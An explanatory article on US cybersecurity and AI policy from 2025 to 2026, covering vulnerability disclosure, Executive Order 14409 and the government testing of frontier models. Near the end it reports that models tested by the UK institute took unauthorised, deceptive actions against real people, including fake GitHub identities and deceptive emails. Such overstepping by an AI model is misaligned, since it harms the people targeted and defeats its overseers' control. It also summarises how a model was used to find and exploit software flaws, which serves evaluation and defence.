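# US federal cybersecurity and AI policy under the second Trump administration

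## Federal agencies, legal instruments and how software flaws are fixed

US federal policy on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence covers how the government protects computer systems from attack and what it asks or demands of the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models). Under the second Trump administration the two have largely become one subject, because frontier models can now find software flaws far faster than human specialists can repair them. President Trump signed the central document, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In it he told agencies to harden their own networks, form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. Much of the policy lies outside the order, in export controls,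 company promises and the government's own secret stock of software flaws.

These disputes are hard to follow without knowing how people fix software flaws and which officials can order whom to do what.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses it. Suppose a file-transfer program running in a few thousand hospitals, banks and government offices mishandles one kind of malformed request, so that anyone who sends such a request can run commands on the machine. The flaw may have existed for years before a security researcher, with or without an AI model, notices it.

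A researcher who finds a software flaw is usually expected to tell the program's maker privately and to publish only once a fix exists or an agreed time has passed. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *CVD Quick Start*, a guide from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is written for finders, reporters, vendors and coordinators. A coordinator is a go-between who can help when the maker does not respond or when one flaw affects many products. In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for makers on receiving such reports. The agencies recommend that a maker publish a reporting policy, promise not to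 take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, and reply within about two or three business days. The promise matters because probing someone else's system can break anti-hacking law.

An attacker can already exploit the flaw at this stage, before any patch exists. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. Secrecy offers limited protection. CISA and its partners warn that malicious actors may find the same flaw independently during a long embargo, the agreed period of silence, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

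The maker's staff then have to validate the report by reproducing the flaw and judging its severity, and develop a fix that breaks nothing else, which is slow. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* in July 2026 that AI now generates reports much faster than people can check them and fix the flaws. Moussouris cites the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models: of nearly 1,600 valid bugs reported, only 97 had a patch. Some of those reports may have been recent, so the figures probably overstate how many bugs will go unpatched in the long run.

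During this process, the flaw receives a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. The number lets the hospital's scanning tool, the maker's notice and a government alert all refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) describe a voluntary, international effort in which authorised organisations, often the makers themselves, assign numbers within a declared scope. To decide whether a problem counts as one flaw or two, they consider, among other things, whether engineers could fix each part independently. Updating a flawed library in a product does not justify a new number. An authority can assign a number before publication, and NIST, the federal standards institute, describes "reserved" as one of the catalogue's status tags.

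Participants all over the world rely on the CVE catalogue, but it depends on US government funding, which it came close to losing in 2025 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). By June 2026 there was a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*).

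Once the patch is ready, the maker releases it with a public advisory and the CVE record. CISA and its partners advise against "silent fixes", where the maker repairs the flaw without mentioning it, because customers are much less likely to install an update whose purpose they don't know. But the release also makes unpatched machines easier to attack, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and work backwards to the flaw.

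A hospital or bank has little time to patch a flaw that attackers want to exploit. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 exploited CVEs from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers exploited 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to the security company Rapid7. Both companies sell security products, but their figures are close. Organisations take far longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, with a median of 87 days, according to a calculation by the ratings firm Moody's reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The samples differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading. Even so, the attacker's best opportunity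 appears to be the period between a patch's release and its installation, which a software maker can do little to shorten.

### Which flaws matter

These percentages describe exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. That distinction has become more important as the totals have climbed. O'Flaherty gives more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. On 18 November, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count had already passed 100,000. Serious flaws have increased too. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026. That was roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding flaws.

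Researchers at Cisco Talos, a threat intelligence unit, found that published CVEs rose 105% on the year, but confirmed exploited ones rose only 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's September 2026 release carried 975 advisories, and attackers had used three of the flaws. A hospital can therefore learn almost nothing about its danger from the number of CVEs. The 37% rise in exploited flaws is still cause for concern.

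CISA's answer to the sorting problem is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a much shorter list of flaws with confirmed use in attacks. In CISA's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a directive of 10 June 2026, the agency tied federal patching deadlines to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine from a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
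- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would success give the attacker total control or only partial control?

The deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a summary by lawyers at Covington. In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether somebody has already broken in, since a patch does not remove an intruder. Low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. An agency gets more time if it takes the affected machine off the internet, and less if the flaw is added to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA allowed 180 days, until 7 December 2026, before the timetable becomes compulsory.

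Moussouris of Luta Security objects that two or three of the four questions are subjective and depend on the organisation. This criticism of the directive seems overstated, because CISA publishes its own answers to all of them except the one about exposure. But none of the questions covers what the machine is used for, so the same flaw could get the same deadline in a server that schedules surgery as in one that prints parking permits. Here the objection seems right, because a central body cannot know a hospital's business better than the hospital does.

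### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

A researcher who wants to fix the file-transfer program and a criminal who wants to rob its users do nearly identical work. Both look for a flaw and then prove that it is usable. A good disclosure report often includes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, which is already most of an exploit. The work differs only at the end, when the researcher reports the flaw to the program's maker. A developer therefore cannot easily train a model to be excellent at finding flaws for defenders and useless to everyone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports measurable changes in the pace of discovery and exploitation.

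It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to patch them all. But the software's maker has the source code, and a single fix, once installed, closes the hole permanently. The Talos researchers, in Hinton's account, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code. They could well be right, but only if people and models do not write new flaws as quickly as they remove old ones, and people may still be attacked in the meantime.

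If defenders have a powerful model for some weeks before the public does, they can find and repair flaws before most attackers can use the same model to look for them. This is the reasoning behind early access for "trusted partners", organisations chosen to receive a model before general release. It works only if defenders both find flaws and get patches installed in those weeks.

### What each agency is for

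CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal agencies and can issue orders to them. It also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list and coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, but its role with private companies is mostly advisory. Recent cuts may have left it with too few staff for this work. "CISA 2015" refers to a law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about threats.

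The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. It spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so it has reasons both to exploit software flaws and to fix them. Under the White House order, its director decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.

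The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, advises the President and tries to keep the agencies' cyber policies consistent, but it does not run their networks. In this field, the Treasury usually deals with the security of banks and payment systems, but the order also made it the lead agency for the clearinghouse, which opened in July 2026 as Gold Eagle, according to Inside Privacy.

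The last two bodies are both part of the Department of Commerce but have different powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST, tests AI models and develops ways of measuring them, but it depends on companies' cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can require a licence and penalise companies that export without one. Executive Order 14409 names neither CAISI nor BIS, although it gives NIST a consulting role.

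### What binds whom

The government acts on cybersecurity and AI through several kinds of instrument, and they differ a great deal in force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it can end | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone Congress covers, including private companies | Congress repeals it, amends it or lets it expire; a court strikes it down | Yes |
| Executive order | Federal agencies; private parties only where the President already has legal power over them | This President or a later one revokes it; Congress can override it | Yes, on whether the President had the power and on what agencies do under it |
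| Binding operational directive | Civilian federal agencies; contractors only through their contracts | Homeland Security, through CISA, revokes or replaces it | Rarely in practice, since the duties run between agencies |
| Export-control order | The companies it names, or anyone exporting a listed item | Commerce withdraws or changes it; Congress changes the law | Only narrowly |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody, as a matter of law | A participant walks away | Usually there is nothing to enforce |

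A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Executive orders also provide no funding, and the tasks in Executive Order 14409 are subject to whatever Congress appropriates. That order includes the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that objects to how an agency treats it would generally have to rely on another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions.

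Companies mostly cannot challenge export controls by arguing that officials reasoned badly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. They can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's authority under the statute, but those cases are harder to win. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

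Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security power to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey, but it exempted national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. CISA can replace directives at will, and its June 2026 directive revoked two older ones. Directives do not formally apply to private companies but may still affect them. Agencies must review their contracts to see what needs changing, and FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, announced that new rules on handling vulnerabilities would become mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match the June directive. In practice, cloud companies that want federal customers therefore have to follow the directive too.

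Voluntary commitments include the safety agreement that the White House and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 (the September accord). A company that breaks a public promise may face a claim for deceiving its customers, but such a promise is much weaker than a legal duty to the government.

The line between voluntary and compulsory measures is less firm than the table suggests. In Executive Order 14409, the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but the disclaimer covers only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves all powers agencies already hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme has to consider those other powers.

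## From deregulation to model testing, January 2025 to June 2026

When President Trump's advisers took office in January 2025, they saw federal oversight of AI models mainly as an obstacle to American companies. Less than seventeen months later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test their strongest models before release. Most of the change came over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced a model that could write working exploits. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the administration had kept more of the earlier policy than its language suggested.

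### What Biden had required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest section relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over private industry for national defence. The section required the Commerce Department to demand regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly the general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious security risk (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm.

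Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on a list of specific dangers. The list, which Biden's officials wrote in 2023, included biological weapons and self-replicating models. It also included finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, the danger that alarmed Washington in 2026.

Until Commerce chose a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. He told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Goldman (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI policy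 team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Trump's technology advisers criticised what they saw as burdensome safety work and licensing regimes. But the reporting section did not require companies to get permission to release a model, or to hand the model over.

### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day through Executive Order 14148, a long list of revocations. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "America's global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It told three advisers, including the special adviser for AI and crypto, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim. Trump asked for an action plan within 180 days but did not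 replace the reports that Biden's order had required. According to CIO Dive, critics at the time had objected that the reports were burdensome and harmed innovation.

The Commerce Department renamed the government's model-testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI. Its first director left, but its staff kept testing models. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Goldman. The administration had therefore ended compulsory reporting but kept voluntary testing, roughly the arrangement it later expanded.

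Trump was also more cautious with ordinary cybersecurity. Biden had signed a broad cyber order, Executive Order 14144, four days before leaving office, and Trump did not revoke it on his first day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought this was probably because the Biden and first Trump administrations had agreed on so much. On 6 June 2025, Trump amended the order through Executive Order 14306. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the changes as line edits that reduced the role of federal agencies and gave private companies more influence.

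The most important cut was to Biden's requirement that the government's software suppliers formally attest that they followed secure development practices. Trump removed it and left suppliers to adopt NIST's guidance voluntarily. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) dismissed the attestations as unproven paperwork that took priority over real security spending. That complaint has some merit, since an attestation is of little use if nobody checks it. But without one, a federal buyer has less basis for holding a supplier accountable if its software turns out to have been carelessly built.

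Trump also struck Biden's digital identity measures. The White House's explanation for this appears to be wrong. Its fact sheet describes a mandate for government-issued digital IDs for illegal immigrants, but Biometric Update quotes Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, as saying that Biden had not ordered the government to issue digital IDs to anybody. The Congressional Research Service's summary supports Grant, stating that Biden had asked for guidance on mobile driving licences and for agencies to start accepting digital proof of identity.

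Much of the rest stayed, as the Federal Register's text of *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) makes clear:

- Work continued on protecting internet routing from hijacking.
- NIST had to update its guidance on secure software development.
- Agencies had to prepare to require a security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, on consumer internet-connected devices they buy, by 4 January 2027.
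- The move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break continued with fewer requirements. Agencies got until 2 January 2030 to support a newer protocol for encrypting internet traffic.

Trump limited sanctions for hacking to foreign persons, although the Congressional Research Service found no case of the government using them against anyone else. He also narrowed agencies' AI work to cyber defence and told them to handle flaws in AI software through their existing procedures.

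### The Action Plan and the Cyber Strategy

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Trump's opening statement calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative, and the plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one of them was for CAISI to work with frontier developers on evaluating their models for national security risks. The administration had therefore recommended testing nine months before Mythos, though few people would have considered it central to the plan.

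Trump's public criticism of Biden's policy did not soften. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he still described it as an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March 2026. At seven pages, it is much shorter than the strategies of the Biden administration and the first Trump administration, according to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of the strategy's six pillars resembles earlier policy, and the National Cyber Director's promised action plan was not released with it. The boldest proposal is to give private companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries'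 networks. This is close to "hacking back", which Congress has debated for years without settling who would approve the targets or who would be liable for mistakes.

The White House promised in the strategy to protect American models and data centres, to use AI agents in network defence, and to expose foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users. These measures all address dangers from abroad. The strategy contains no plan to test American models before release and no suggestion that an American company's new product might create a national security problem, as one did a month later.

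### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it would not release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and said it was already discussing the model with US officials (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

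In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, made a guess, ran the program to check it, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported vulnerability was real and important.

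One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one machine sends data to another, the receiver can acknowledge some pieces and leave gaps, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it began. Anyone who could connect to the machine could therefore name a starting point so far away that the arithmetic overflowed, and the system would treat the same number as both too low and too high. It would then delete the only gap on the list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total.

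Carlini and colleagues give two comparisons with older models, which tell more about the change than any single bug:

- They asked the models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code, into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more.
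- They ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 produced between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second, and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. On ten fully patched targets it reached the fifth, where an attacker controls what the program does next.

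The 181 Firefox exploits worked in a shell that runs the JavaScript engine by itself, so they can't be counted as 181 ways to take over a browser. They are still strong evidence that the newer model is better at writing exploits, because the older model had the same flaws to work with.

Anthropic's best-known claim, that the model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities, is less well supported. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The larger figure is reliable only if the unreviewed reports are equally accurate. They might not be, because Anthropic sends the bugs it rates most severe to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch in April, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the details. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some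 findings so that it could later prove it had held them. The company also had a commercial interest in the model's reputation. The surge in serious published flaws by June 2026 fits its account, although other models may have contributed.

The sceptics' case was stronger on discovery, because older models could already find real bugs. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of them genuine. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into pieces of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. The large jump was in exploitation, so Anthropic and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to.

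It was unclear by the summer whether the jump had changed actual attacks. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House and now runs an industry group for sharing threat information, said the group's members saw attackers using AI to work faster and at slightly larger scale, but not the flood that analysts had predicted. CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026) quotes Daniel and adds that older commercial, open-source and Chinese models could already do what certain private threat reports described. Those reports prompted later export controls on two newer Anthropic models, so this is not direct evidence against the claims for Mythos Preview.

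### Eight weeks of drafting

While this argument continued, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called financial executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities, to selected companies and agencies, which made it harder to dismiss Mythos as one company's publicity.

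In early May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug".

The draft order was much milder than that. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) found that both the draft and the final text made testing voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The dispute was over how long the government could have a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

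They had a serious commercial reason, because 90 days could use up a large part of a developer's lead. According to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open-source and foreign models are four to seven months behind the leading American ones. There was also a security reason, because banks and software makers would have had to wait for the model while the government examined it.

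Trump was due to sign the executive order on Thursday 21 May but called it off when invited executives were already travelling to Washington, according to Fortune (2026). He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to put a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that between Wednesday night and Thursday morning Trump had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI and crypto adviser.

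What they told him is less certain. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks "hated" the order, and that it was "just something doomers wanted", a jibe at people who fear an AI catastrophe. Lennett attributes the last remark to Sacks, but Axios attributes it to the unnamed source. The industry was also divided, with OpenAI supporting the order, according to a Politico account relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

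Trump signed the order twelve days later, on 2 June. The final text cut the 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was otherwise nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a voluntary order does almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that the order was not really voluntary and that officials would use it to gain control over much more than security.

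### Why the administration changed course

Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber incidents at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that the White House had received "an education". In Kelly's account, officials arrived wanting to remove every limit and then learned what the models could do. The dates support this, since nothing in the March strategy points to the June order, and Mythos was the one large event in between. Biden's officials had predicted the same danger in 2023, but even in early 2026 Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 showed a success rate near zero at developing exploits without human help. A sensible person could have thought the reporting rules premature in January 2025 and still wanted testing in May 2026.

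Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams put more weight on industry in their CSIS analysis. They argue that the delay and the shorter window confirm the "astonishing sway" of technology executives, and that Mythos did very little to change the administration's approach. They add that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The cancelled ceremony is good evidence that a few people could stop an order overnight, but weaker evidence that they controlled the policy. Testing was voluntary before they intervened, the order came back within two weeks, and those who wanted 14 days did not get them. Industry pressure seems to explain the missing 60 days better than it explains why an order was issued at all.

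Others saw plain inconsistency. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the May plans "a 180" in Goldman's article, and worried that the administration wanted evaluations as a political tool. The White House admitted no change of direction. In its fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and in the opening lines of the order, it presented the policy as more of the same support for innovation. The two presidents' orders overlap less than either account implies:

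| | Biden's Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What do they provide? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself before wider release |
| Which models? | Those above a published level of computing power | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Which dangers? | Several, including biological weapons and hacking | Mainly hacking |

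Trump's order requires less and covers less than Biden's, but it gives the government a chance to examine a model directly before others get it, which Biden's reporting rules did not. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as broadly continuing the federal preference for voluntary evaluation, while shifting the focus from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security. Based on the order's text alone, that reading seems more accurate than "a 180".

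The charge of inconsistency became stronger later in June, when the administration suddenly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop described the new scrutiny as far stricter than Biden's and could not establish why officials had set the limits where they did. Even Kelly, who sees merit in the administration's position, said it had not been clear, though she thought clarity on this subject was "really hard to achieve."

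## Government testing of frontier models before release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, about a page long, sets up the whole scheme for testing frontier models before release. President Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to produce a secret test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary procedure for the developers of the strongest models. Officials say they met the deadline, but they have refused to publish the procedure. As of early November, the order was the only part of the scheme that outsiders could read in full.

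### What the order sets up

Under Section 3(a) of the White House order, the agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as giving the NSA director that decision too, which is probably what the drafters meant. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's results.

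This part of the scheme applies to AI models whether or not their developers volunteer them. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute warned that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about the label, but the NSA can't test an unreleased model that it doesn't have, so a developer who doesn't volunteer a model can probably postpone the label until release. Section 3 attaches no duties to the label. The risk for a developer is what officials might do about a labelled model under other laws.

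Section 3(b) is the voluntary part. It lets a developer:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", as Mondaq correctly reports. Many summaries misstate this. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that developers have up to 30 days to submit models "prior to their public release". If a developer plans to give a model to banks and software makers on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May, the government can have it from 30 January, three months before the public does.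 The partners then have two months to find and fix flaws. The order sets no length for the partners' period, and a developer could skip it. The order also sets no limit on how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered, although they may need access to the model to decide.

Section 3(c) is the disclaimer of mandatory licensing, which also covers preclearance and permits but leaves agencies' other powers, such as export controls, alone.

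### What a cyber benchmark measures

A cyber benchmark is a set of hacking tasks whose results testers can check. In a simple task, testers hide a string of text inside a deliberately vulnerable machine, and the model passes if it retrieves the string. In harder ones, the model has to write a working exploit for a known flaw, or cross a simulated company network one machine at a time. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completes, or how far it gets. The tasks in the government's tests are secret, but a White House official said the tests check whether models can identify vulnerabilities and penetrate external networks, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*.

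The government may also have ended the best public source of comparable results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reported an account that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Developers and the UK's AI Security Institute still publish some of their findings, which show why a threshold is hard to set.

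A model's score depends on how many attempts the testers make. A model that fails a task once may succeed if it tries a thousand times. Mythos Preview's OpenBSD finding took roughly that many attempts, and many criminal groups could afford to run as many. The NSA therefore has to set a testing budget as well as a passing score.

Testers also have to decide whether to disable a model's safeguards, which include classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. When the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it turned off key classifiers and gave the models internet access, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Such a test measures what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its filters, while a test with the safeguards on measures the lesser help an ordinary customer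 would get. Both measurements are useful, but a model could pass a threshold with its safeguards off and fall well short of it with them on.

In the British tests, the two models also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 separate incidents. The order's benchmark covers only skill and would miss such behaviour, yet a model slightly below the threshold could be more dangerous in use than a more skilful model that keeps to its instructions.

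The pace of improvement also makes a fixed threshold hard to maintain. In Anthropic's Firefox test, a threshold almost anywhere between the scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have separated the two. But if open and foreign models are only months behind, a fixed threshold will soon cover a large share of new models. Officials would then have to test them all or raise the threshold, letting models with abilities that alarmed them a few months earlier go untested. That might be reasonable if defenders had already repaired the flaws such models can find. The right threshold seems to depend as much on the state of the world's software, which no benchmark of models can measure, as on the models themselves.

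### CAISI and its agreements

The government already had CAISI to test models. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, but its main job stayed broadly similar. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* describes that job as assessing advanced models for cyber and biological risks before widespread adoption.

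CAISI tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with five developers. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. According to Tech Jack Solutions, CAISI has no statutory power to delay or block a model or to publish its findings. Businesses that buy the models don't receive the results.

The agreements are in some ways broader than the order, since they include biological risks and continue after release. But Trump gave NIST only a consulting role and gave control of the threshold to the NSA, which also exploits software flaws for its own operations. A developer could go through two sets of government tests. Because the procedure is secret, outsiders can't tell whether one set counts towards the other.

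### What is known of the August framework

Most of what outsiders know about the procedure, which officials call the framework, comes from unnamed people familiar with a White House briefing on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft beforehand, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies also attended the briefing. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September.

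These accounts need some caution for that reason. The fullest are Nolan's and an earlier Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, and they largely agree:

- A covered frontier model is a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework. Nothing in it restricts them after release.
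- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

One person told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies, "you know what I mean", even though the order calls for a measured threshold of cyber ability. The classified threshold may be more precise, in which case people at the briefing might not have seen it. Excluding open models, however, is a change from the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models.

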